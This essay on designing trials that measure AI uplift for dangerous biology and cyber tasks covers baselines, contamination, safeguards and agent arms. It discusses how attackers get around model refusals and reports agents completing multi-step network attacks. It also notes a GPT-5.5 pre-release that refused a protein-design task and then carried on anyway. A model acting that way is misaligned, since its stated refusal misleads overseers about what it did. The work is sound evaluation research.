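If each expert did one task with a model and another with ordinary tools, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.7, 30 experts would give as precise an estimate as 200 divided between two arms. Experts may carry little over from one task to the next in an afternoon of troubleshooting. But they can't practically start again with a fresh task when a project takes months, and a model's help to experts would be most worrying on projects of that length.

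## What the control group may use, and what it stands for

An estimate of uplift depends on the control group's tools as much as on the participants' skill. The same model can show a large uplift over a search engine but almost none over last year's chatbot. Researchers have to decide which alternative matters, then make sure that control participants have it and nothing better.

### Six possible baselines

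Suppose 30% of novices succeed at a task with a new model whose safeguards are off. The table gives invented success rates for control arms with six different sets of tools.

| What the control arm may use | Control arm succeeds | Uplift from the new model | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web with all AI blocked | 10% | 20 points | The effect of having AI at all |
| The web as it is now, with AI summaries in search results | 14% | 16 points | The effect of adding this model to ordinary browsing |
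| Last year's models, also without safeguards | 28% | 2 points | The effect of one new model |
| Freely downloadable models | 24% | 6 points | The effect of the new model on people who can already run one of their own |
| The same new model with its safeguards on | 16% | 14 points | The effect of removing the safeguards |
| A knowledgeable colleague | 45% | −15 points | How the model compares with expert help |

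The new model performs the same in every row, but its measured uplift is 20 points over a control group that uses the web without AI and only 2 points over one that uses last year's models.

A government that wants to know how far AI has changed the threat from novices needs a control group without AI. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, freely downloadable models are an especially important baseline, because no company can withdraw them once people have copies. Comparing AI with help from a colleague matters most for attackers who work alone, since they have no expert to ask.

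In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparing them with appropriate base cases. The increase in the invented example could be minimal or substantial depending on the base case, so a threshold needs to specify which base case it uses.

Even without AI, the web contains a lot of helpful software. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete.

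Using the latest available models as the baseline can hide gains that build up over several releases. Suppose a developer treats a gain of 10 percentage points as dangerous, and each of five successive models adds 6 points to the one before. None crosses the threshold, but together they raise the success rate from 10% to 40%. Another interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A developer can avoid it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline.

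A trial needs fewer participants when the web is the baseline. By the standard approximation for 80% power, detecting the rise from 10% to 30% in the first row takes about 60 people per arm, but detecting the rise from 28% to 30% in the third takes about 8,000. A trial of ordinary size can therefore show that AI as a whole makes a large difference, but it usually cannot measure how much one more release adds.

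### How Active Site kept AI out of its control arm

Limiting a control group to "internet only" takes an elaborate set of restrictions. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and smartphones to use during study hours, and blocked all known AI tools on both the devices and the network, including chatbot websites and the AI overviews in search results. People in the assisted arm could use only models from three chosen developers, so the team also blocked tools such as Reddit Answers, an AI feature inside a discussion site, for them.

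Control participants could read discussion forums, question-and-answer sites and social media, but could not post, comment or vote. The team blocked email, messaging apps and chatrooms because participants could have used them to get help from other people. Software on the devices recorded which applications and websites people used. The two arms worked in separate rooms, which made it harder for participants with a model to pass its advice to the control group.

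Rules that stop both arms from posting questions online make the comparison clean, but they also remove a source of advice that a real novice has. Someone whose experiment fails can normally describe it on a forum and wait for a reply. A chatbot offers much the same help faster, so the measured uplift may include help that a forum would otherwise have supplied. The trial therefore estimates uplift for a person who works without human advice, and the figure could be lower for someone with a helpful online community.

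The study could not enforce its restrictions on participants' own devices at home. In a survey at the end of the study or on withdrawal, 4 of the 76 control participants said they had used AI to help with the study. Two had used it once and two occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Sixty-five said they had never used it, and seven did not answer. Hong and colleagues found that excluding the four who had used AI did not change any conclusion.

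People may not admit to breaking a rule, so four is probably a minimum. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected cheating to be a bigger problem in these trials, where almost anyone can open a chatbot, than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually have no way to get the drug.

### AI inside the web

Deciding what counts as AI is harder than blocking chatbots. A search engine may answer a question with a summary written by a language model, which the user may read without choosing to use AI. Zhang and colleagues hid these summaries from their control participants, as did Active Site. A trial that leaves them visible measures what a chatbot adds to a web that already contains some AI.

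Suppose that using a model raises the chance of success by 20 points and that reading AI summaries gives a quarter of that benefit. If 60% of the control arm reads them, its success rate rises by 3 points (0.60 × 0.25 × 20). Secret use of the model itself by 15% of the control arm would cause the same error, but this one could occur with everyone following the rules.

Web pages written with AI are harder to filter out because they are seldom labelled. A control participant may read an AI-written laboratory guide on a site that no filter would block. Such pages could raise the control arm's success rate if they explain things clearly, or lower it if they repeat the models' mistakes. The assisted arm can read them too, but people who get answers from a chatbot may rely on them less.

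A trial today can't fully recreate the web as it was before chatbots. Researchers could limit the control arm to an archived copy from, say, 2021, but this would also remove every scientific paper and video published since. They would then measure the value of recent human work along with the value of AI.

### How contamination shrinks the result

When some control participants use AI and some assisted participants do not, the difference between the arms becomes smaller than the effect of using AI. Let *b* be the success rate without AI, *e* the effect of using it, and *u*ₐ and *u*꜀ the shares of the assisted and control arms that use it. The success rates are then *b* + *e* × *u*ₐ and *b* + *e* × *u*꜀. Random assignment makes *b* the same in both arms on average, so it cancels out:

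$$\text{observed difference} = e \times (u_a - u_c)$$

If the true effect is 20 points, 90% of the assisted arm uses AI and 15% of the control arm does too, the observed difference is

$$20 \times (0.90 - 0.15) = 15 \text{ points}$$

A reader who takes the 15-point difference as the effect of using AI will underestimate that effect, which is 20 points, by a quarter. The trial also needs almost 80% more people to detect a 15-point difference than to detect a 20-point one with the same power.

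Dividing 15 by 0.75 recovers the 20 points if everyone who uses AI gains equally from it. But people who break the rules to get a model may gain the most.

Suppose that 15% of people would use AI in either arm and gain 40 points from it. Another 75% would use it only if assigned to it, and would gain 16 points. The remaining 10% would never use it. The average gain among people who use AI in the assisted arm is still 20 points, but the observed difference is now 12 points, because the first group uses AI in both arms and succeeds equally often in each. Dividing by 0.75 gives 16 points, which is the correct gain for the second group but doesn't measure the gain for the first, who may be more like a determined attacker.

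The formula also treats use as all or nothing. Someone who asks one question in eight weeks counts the same as someone who consults a model every day. Counting questions would not solve this, because a single answer can sometimes get someone past an obstacle.

In the Active Site trial, contamination was probably too small to explain the lack of a clear gain in completion. Two of the 77 people in the assisted arm left without ever using the models. In the control arm, four participants admitted using AI and seven gave no answer. If the other 75 people in the assisted arm all count as users, the gap in use between the arms was about 92 percentage points counting only the four, or about 83 counting all eleven. Correcting for this would raise the observed gain in cell culture from 13.6 points to between 14.8 and 16.4. The correction can't turn the main result into a gain, because slightly fewer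 people finished the core tasks in the assisted arm than in the control arm.

Whether AI use by control participants is an error depends on the baseline. It is contamination if the trial aims to compare AI with no AI. But if the aim is to measure what official access adds for people who already use AI when they want to, the 15 points in the first example need no correction.

### When people no longer want to work without AI

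A strictly enforced ban on AI in the control arm can instead make a trial overstate what AI adds. Someone who has relied on chatbots for years may have become slow at finding and comparing sources, and may do worse without AI than a similar person would have done before chatbots existed. Suppose such a person has a 10% chance of success with the web alone and 30% with the model, but would have had a 15% chance with the web alone if they had stayed in practice. The trial finds an uplift of 20 percentage points, of which 5 come from lost practice. The 20-point figure correctly describes the effect of suddenly losing access, but AI has added only 15 points to what the person could otherwise have done.

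The laboratory trial shows little sign of such a handicap. Hong and colleagues report that both arms described similar levels of frustration and effort throughout. However, the trial took place in the summer of 2025, and the participants were new to the work, so they had no old habits to unlearn.

#### METR's trial of software developers

People may also refuse to join the control arm, as METR found when it tried to repeat a trial of programmers. The first trial used data from February to June 2025 on experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. They listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2025) worried that people would overgeneralise this surprising result and conclude that AI tools are not useful.

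METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR regards both as unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the sample. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

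Withholding tasks from a trial can make it underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, an average saving of 26%. If the developer withholds half of the 40, the average saving on the remaining tasks is 20%. The random assignment still works, but the trial covers only half of the tasks where AI helps most.

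Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest work, the remaining times make working without AI look faster than it is. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up their tools, so growing attachment to AI is only part of the explanation.

METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, arrives at a speedup of about 20%. The reanalysis uses values chosen to lean towards high speedups in order to explore the effect of selection, so the 20% shows how much selection could matter and is not a best estimate.

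In February 2026 METR said it was changing the design and described several options. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept the restriction on AI use. It could give everyone fixed tasks, which would prevent developers from choosing what to submit but make the tasks less like their usual work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce developers' selective choice of tasks, but a person facing weeks without AI would have even more reason to refuse, and the trial would have less statistical power.

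Uplift trials on dangerous tasks set the tasks in advance, so participants cannot hold back the ones where AI would help most, but they can still decline to enrol. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, which is unavoidable in a randomised trial. As AI becomes part of daily life, the people most skilled with it may be the least willing to risk eight weeks without it. Their absence would make the measured uplift lower than the real uplift for the users of greatest concern.

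### Safeguards as part of what the trial tests

Turning a model's safeguards off changes what a trial measures. With safeguards off, the trial estimates the uplift for someone the safeguards would not stop. This is the relevant estimate for deciding how much protection a model needs, or what would follow if somebody stole it. When safeguards are on and the model refuses some requests, as it did for half of the assisted participants in RAND's cyber trial, the trial estimates the uplift that people like the participants still get despite the refusals.

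Real attackers may be better or worse than participants at getting around refusals. Suppose the model adds 20 points for people who evade its safeguards and 4 points for those who do not. If *g* is the share who evade them, then

$$\text{uplift with safeguards on} = 20g + 4(1-g)$$

The trial finds an uplift of 5.6 points if 10% of participants get around the safeguards, but attackers' uplift is 13.6 points if 60% of them do. This calculation leaves out any time lost in trying. McCaslin and colleagues warn that moderately sophisticated attackers could get around many existing safeguards fairly easily. A low uplift in a trial where the model refuses some requests is therefore reassuring only if participants tried as hard to get around the refusals as attackers would.

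"Safeguards off" is imprecise because a developer may train a model to refuse, filter its answers with a separate classifier, or remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Switching off the classifier, as in the laboratory trial, leaves the other two in place. Removing trained refusals can also make a model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues cite two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them. Testing the version without safeguards may therefore understate what a skilled person could get from the original.

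One reporting standard asks developers to state which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to bypass them. For full marks, developers must also describe how rigorous those attempts were. Readers of an uplift trial need the same information to tell whether a small effect was due to the model's limited knowledge or its refusals to help.

### Remedies

#### Several control arms

Adding a third arm is the most direct way to handle disagreement over the baseline. One arm could use the web without AI, another the best freely downloadable model, and a third the new model. The trial would then measure both the total effect of AI and how much the new model adds over the downloadable one, using the same tasks and similar participants.

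Adding a third arm makes each comparison less precise. With 300 people, two arms have 150 each and three arms have 100, which widens the confidence interval for each comparison by about 22%. The comparison between two good models will often be inconclusive, although it may still rule out a large difference. Researchers who can run only two arms should choose the baseline that their main decision requires, even if comparing against the web would produce a more striking result.

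#### Frozen model versions

Developers often change a model without changing its name. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was planning a cybersecurity study when the model began to refuse far more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm are using different tools. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison between the arms can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing product.

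Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee a fixed version of a model for the length of a study and label it clearly. Researchers depend on the developers' cooperation for this. A fixed version suits a test of one model, but an attacker would switch to a better model as soon as it appeared. Hong and colleagues let their assisted arm switch too, adding GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August 2025. Their result therefore measures the effect of access to the best models of that summer, not of any single model.

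Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through Zhang and colleagues' trial of written tasks, but only 11% of participants then used it, and it had no significant effect on the results.

#### Compliance logs

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking which tools participants use, for example with activity logs or screen recordings, and defining compliance in advance. Compliance could mean, for example, using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. The main analysis should still compare all participants by the group they were assigned to, with an estimate of the effect of using the tool, corrected for non-compliance, as a check.

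Logs from study devices cannot record what participants do on their own phones at home. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty. Participants should answer more honestly under an amnesty than in a survey where admitting AI use might lose them their bonus.

Another proposal was to exclude control participants who break the rules by using AI. Like excluding dropouts, this could bias the comparison, because these participants may be the most determined or desperate. It is safer to keep them in the main analysis and report separately whether excluding them changes the result, as Hong and colleagues did.

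The guidelines also suggest offering the control group access to AI after the study. That might persuade some reluctant people to enrol, though it would not help a developer who needs to finish work this month. In a trial of dangerous tasks, researchers should offer the ordinary product with its safeguards on.

#### A stated reference date

"Compared with the internet" means something different now than it did in 2021, so researchers should say when the trial took place, which AI features the control arm could see, and which downloadable models existed at the time. The guidelines' template for reporting results would cover most of this, since it includes the comparison condition and the study period.

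With a date, readers can also tell which conclusions are outdated. If somebody later releases a free model as good as the one in the trial, the uplift over a web without AI stays the same, but the uplift over freely available tools may fall to almost nothing. Researchers can test both models on the same questions to see whether such a fall is likely. But the medical trials showed that a model's score on its own can be a poor guide to how well people do with it, so only another trial could confirm the fall.

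## When an AI agent can do the task without a skilled person

In most of the trials so far, a model gave advice and a person did the work. An agent carries out the steps itself, so the person's knowledge of the field matters less, and the result depends more on whether they can start the agent, give it a sensible goal and notice when it has gone wrong.

Suppose a person has a chance *p*₀ of succeeding with ordinary tools, a competently run agent has a chance *m*, and a share *s* of people can run the agent competently. If everyone else falls back on ordinary tools, then

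$$\text{success with the agent} = s\,m + (1-s)\,p_0 \qquad\qquad \text{uplift} = s\,(m-p_0)$$

In this invented example, the agent succeeds 95% of the time and 80% of each group can run it.

| | Ordinary tools | With the agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 77% | 72 points |
| Technically trained people | 30% | 82% | 52 points |

The agent narrows the gap between the groups from 25 points to 5, because most people in both now rely on the same software. If only 40% of the novices could run the agent, 41% of all novices would succeed and the gap would widen to 41 points. Nearly all of that gap would come from skill with the agent rather than knowledge of the field.

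Small trials can detect effects this large. About ten people per arm would usually be enough for the novices in the table, whereas detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes hundreds per arm. But the same tasks would be of little use for measuring later models, because an agent that already succeeds 95% of the time has almost no room to improve.

### RAND's retest of its cyber challenges

In June 2026 Sperisen and colleagues published a retest of the challenges from RAND's 157-person cyber trial. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in the prompts and intervened only slightly, to work around frozen processes. In the human trial, almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot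 and eight hours.

The contrast is striking, but the newer models were only one of several changes.

| | Human trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Several from 2025 | Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| What the model did | Answered questions | Ran commands and pursued the goal |
| Who operated it | Recruited participants | RAND's researchers |
| Comparison group | Randomly assigned, without AI | None |

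Nobody was randomised in the retest, so it shows what the agent can do but does not estimate uplift. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would show how much of the change came from autonomy. Giving the agent to novices would show how many could use it.

RAND concludes that people with no security expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. This is plausible, but the retest included no such people. Its four authors had all worked on the human trial, so they presumably knew what progress on each challenge looked like. A novice might not recognise a frozen process, or might interrupt an agent that was doing well. RAND accepts that some non-technical people may find installation daunting, but adds that chatbots can help with that too.

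The researchers also saw one model use progress that another had already made, which saved time and money. They conclude that a partly repaired system may be easier for the next agent to attack. Such a run also doesn't test the second model from a fresh start, so researchers need to reset the target before every attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks support the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in 3 of 10. The institute cautions that its evidence does not show how the models would perform against defended company systems.

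The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of ten is still unreliable, but if nobody is defending the system, an attacker can run the agent again. Five independent attempts with a 30% chance each give an 83% chance of at least one success.

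### What the operator still contributes

A skilled operator can still help by choosing where the agent should look. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents solved 9 of 10 challenges, but they did worse when given a broad area to search, and each success then cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. SC Media reports that one agent in the study took about 500 actions over an hour without finding a weakness that a human analyst found in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that having a human direct and an AI execute works best for now.

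Most practice exercises name the target in advance, so they leave out much of this direction. RAND's retest may therefore understate how useful the operator's field knowledge would be to a real attacker. The hardest problems may also still need experts. At the NeuroGrid contest in late 2025, there were three challenges that no team with AI agents solved, and the best human-only team solved more challenges than any of those teams, according to Help Net Security.

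Spending more on computing can replace some of the operator's skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising an agent's computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". Researchers running a trial with agents therefore have to state how much each participant could spend on computing, just as they state how many hours participants had in a trial with chatbots.

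### Models alone against novices with models

Written biology tests can be given both to a model alone and to a person using one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, Hindustan Times reports scores of 28% for novices with models, 22% for experts and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. These figures cover different models and different questions, so they don't show that involving a novice halves a model's score.

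| Who answered | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the web only | 5.1% | 60 of the 322 |
| Experts | 22.1% | Selections matched to each expert's specialities |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% | 60 of the 322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 37.6% | The whole test |
| o3 alone | 43.8% | The whole test |
| A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 alone | 52.0% | The whole test |

The novices' scores come from Zhang and colleagues. The experts' score and those of the two 2025 models come from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. SecureBio, which developed the test, tailored the questions to each expert. A typical virologist would probably score below 22.1% on the whole test, because it covers methods outside their speciality.

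The fairest comparison is with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because novices in the study could use both. The gap between the novices and these models alone is 10 to 16 points, about half the 27 to 33 points in the press figures. This gap is also approximate, because the novices answered only 60 of the questions, and o3's score on a random 60 could vary by chance from about 32% to 55%.

Hindustan Times does not name the models that scored 55% to 61%, and that range is higher than SecureBio's results on the whole test. A version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52.0%, the highest score it had recorded at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in June, scored about 54% without OpenAI's Codex agent software, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The press figures may refer to the text-only questions, which SecureBio scores separately, or to tests that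 other organisations ran.

A novice who copied o3's answer every time would have scored about 44%, a gain of 39 points over the web alone, compared with the 23 points the study measured. The uplift in such a trial therefore depends on how people used the model, while the model's score when working alone indicates what they could have gained by copying its answers. Judging by their notes, about four in five assisted participants asked a model for a direct answer at least once, but about half were unsure which model to believe.

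Novices using models do not always score lower than the models alone. On the study's test about human pathogens, assisted novices scored 41.3% and models alone averaged 41.1%. Test questions are also easier to delegate to a model than a failed experiment is, because an expert has already described the problem and listed the possible answers, while a novice whose experiment has failed must describe the problem themselves.

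### Results that arrive after newer models

METR reports that four frontier models came out while Active Site was running its laboratory trial. Hindustan Times also counts four, but says they came out during the six months it took to publish the results. Either way, better models were already available by the time readers learned how much the mid-2025 models helped novices. Active Site plans to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, which will probably have the same problem.

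The cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues started in September 2025, and RAND published it on 28 May 2026. The retest, published four weeks later, describes AI capabilities as of April. So when RAND reported that people with chatbots had rarely completed the harder challenges, a commercially available agent could already complete all of them.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would almost quadruple in the nine months between the start of the cyber trial and its publication. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. Being able to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into uplift, but such rapid growth is a good reason not to apply an old null result to a new model.

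A finding of uplift is more likely to hold for later models than a finding of little uplift. If a 2025 model helped novices do something dangerous, a more capable successor probably would too, unless its safeguards were stronger. Decision-makers should therefore give an old finding of little uplift less weight than an equally old finding of large uplift.

### Proposals for keeping up

#### Trials twice a year

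METR proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, which would be a large increase, and using benchmarks to cover the releases in between. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. It argues that a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, is a bigger obstacle than money.

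More frequent trials help only if the results also appear quickly. If a trial starts every *F* months and each one takes *L* months from start to publication, then

$$L \;\le\; \text{age of the newest published result} \;\le\; L + F$$

If trials ran every six months with the cyber trial's nine-month delay, the newest result would always be between 9 and 15 months old. Cutting the delay to three months would reduce that age to between 3 and 9 months. Running more trials without cutting the delay could never bring the age below nine months. To shorten the delay, teams could check the preregistered main result, give it to governments and developers immediately, and publish the full paper later.

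METR's plan assumes that developers can correct a release decision, for example by strengthening the safeguards on a model that runs on the company's servers. The plan does not work for a model that anyone can download. Its benchmarks are also a weak point, because two trials a year provide few chances to learn how a given score relates to uplift, and that relationship could change when people switch from chatbots to agents.

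Hindustan Times considers the opposite remedy: developers could slow their releases or restrict a model until someone has measured its uplift. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is a precedent, although the concern there was cybersecurity. A restriction would give researchers time, but any company would find it hard to wait a year while they prepared a trial, so they have to finish preparing before the model exists.

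#### Continuous enrolment

METR suggests that if decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting and observe new participants as new models appeared, instead of assembling a laboratory and a team for each trial. It adds that including another model is easy once participants are in place, because most of the costs are fixed.

That is true if assisted participants get one more model to choose from. To measure the new model separately, researchers need to assign a new group of people to it and keep adding people to the control group. Suppose that 10% of control participants succeed in January and 16% in December, because search engines have added better AI summaries. If 30% of the people who start with a new model in December succeed, its uplift over the web that month is 14 points, rather than the 20 points that a comparison with January's control participants would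 give.

Checking the data repeatedly also raises the risk of a false positive. If a model has no effect and researchers test for one after each of five equal batches of participants, using the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Researchers can prevent this increase by setting stricter thresholds in advance. A continuous trial would suit questions that can be answered quickly, such as whether novices can complete a cyber challenge, better than questions that require an eight-week course of laboratory work.

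#### Reusable task libraries

The solutions that Paskov and colleagues found in their interviews include standardised task libraries and evaluation systems with recorded versions. RAND's retest shows the benefit, as the researchers could reuse existing challenges to test an agent soon after the human trial.

The tasks in a library need replacing regularly, however. Solutions can leak into training data, and tasks that were too hard for people with chatbots in 2025 were so easy for agents in 2026 that the scores did not distinguish one agent from another. A sensible library would keep some tasks secret, include several that no current agent can complete, and leave a few old tasks unchanged so that researchers could compare results over time.

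#### Agent arms

The most direct test of RAND's conclusion would randomly assign novices to ordinary tools, a chatbot or an agent. Researchers would also run the agent themselves on the same tasks. If 5% succeed with ordinary tools, 50% succeed with the agent and the researchers' own runs succeed 95% of the time, the novices have gained half of what the agent could offer:

$$\frac{0.50-0.05}{0.95-0.05} = 0.5$$

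Under the simple model at the start, this fraction estimates *s*, the share of people who can run the agent competently.

The set-up could decide the result. If installing the agent is part of the barrier, participants should do it themselves. All participants should have the same spending limit, and the logs should record each time a person redirects the agent. Some participants should be good at using AI but know nothing about security, because an agent is most likely to replace expertise for them.

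Researchers should also score the agent's work rather than the wording of its replies. SecureBio found that the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a protein-design task and then continued anyway, in some cases finishing it. Counting every refusal message as a failure would make the agent look safer than it was.

#### Active defenders

The retest by Sperisen and colleagues measured only offence. AI may also help defenders, which is one reason to include active defenders in future tests. These invented success rates for an attack show why both sides matter.

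| | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 20% | 10% |
| Attacker with AI | 60% | 30% |

AI raises the attacker's success rate by 40 percentage points if the defender has no AI, and by 20 points if the defender has it. If both sides adopt AI, the success rate rises from 20% to 30%. An exercise without a defender can't measure any of these differences.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a version of such a test in which agents attack and defend at the same time. The defenders must keep their services running, because otherwise they could stop every attack by switching the system off. The paper notes that such tests remain scarce. Human defenders would make the tests more realistic, but a trial would need many defenders to separate the effect of the attacker's AI from variation in the security team's performance. An automated defender that behaves the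 same way every time would be cheaper and would make results easier to compare across trials.

Tests against passive systems would still be worth keeping, since many real systems have nobody monitoring them. RAND thinks it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already.

### Where people still limit the result

Agents have advanced furthest on tasks done entirely on a computer. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median human expert on three such tasks. One task was to write code for a laboratory robot, which two models did perfectly in every run. Someone would still have to obtain the robot, supply it with good materials, keep it working and recognise a contaminated result.

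The chance of completing a project is the chance that the design is right multiplied by the chance that the hands-on work then succeeds. Suppose the second chance is 40%, close to the rate among the Active Site participants who had chosen the right materials and method for cloning. An agent that raised the chance of a right design from 50% to 100% would double the chance of completion from 20% to 40%, the most that better design alone could achieve.

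AI models can't yet reliably design protocols on their own either. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic found Mythos Preview and Opus help experts with doctorates work much faster and write better protocols for complex virology, but every protocol contained critical errors. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often developed it further instead of suggesting an alternative. SecureBio's reviewers judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

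The speed of feedback may explain much of the difference between the fields. An agent attacking a practice network gets a response within seconds and can correct itself hundreds of times in an hour. In cell culture, an agent has to wait days for a person to notice a mistake and describe it, so working through a beginner limits an agent as much as it limits a chatbot. Laboratory trials will therefore continue to need human participants after cyber trials no longer do, and they will remain slow because they have to wait for cells to grow.
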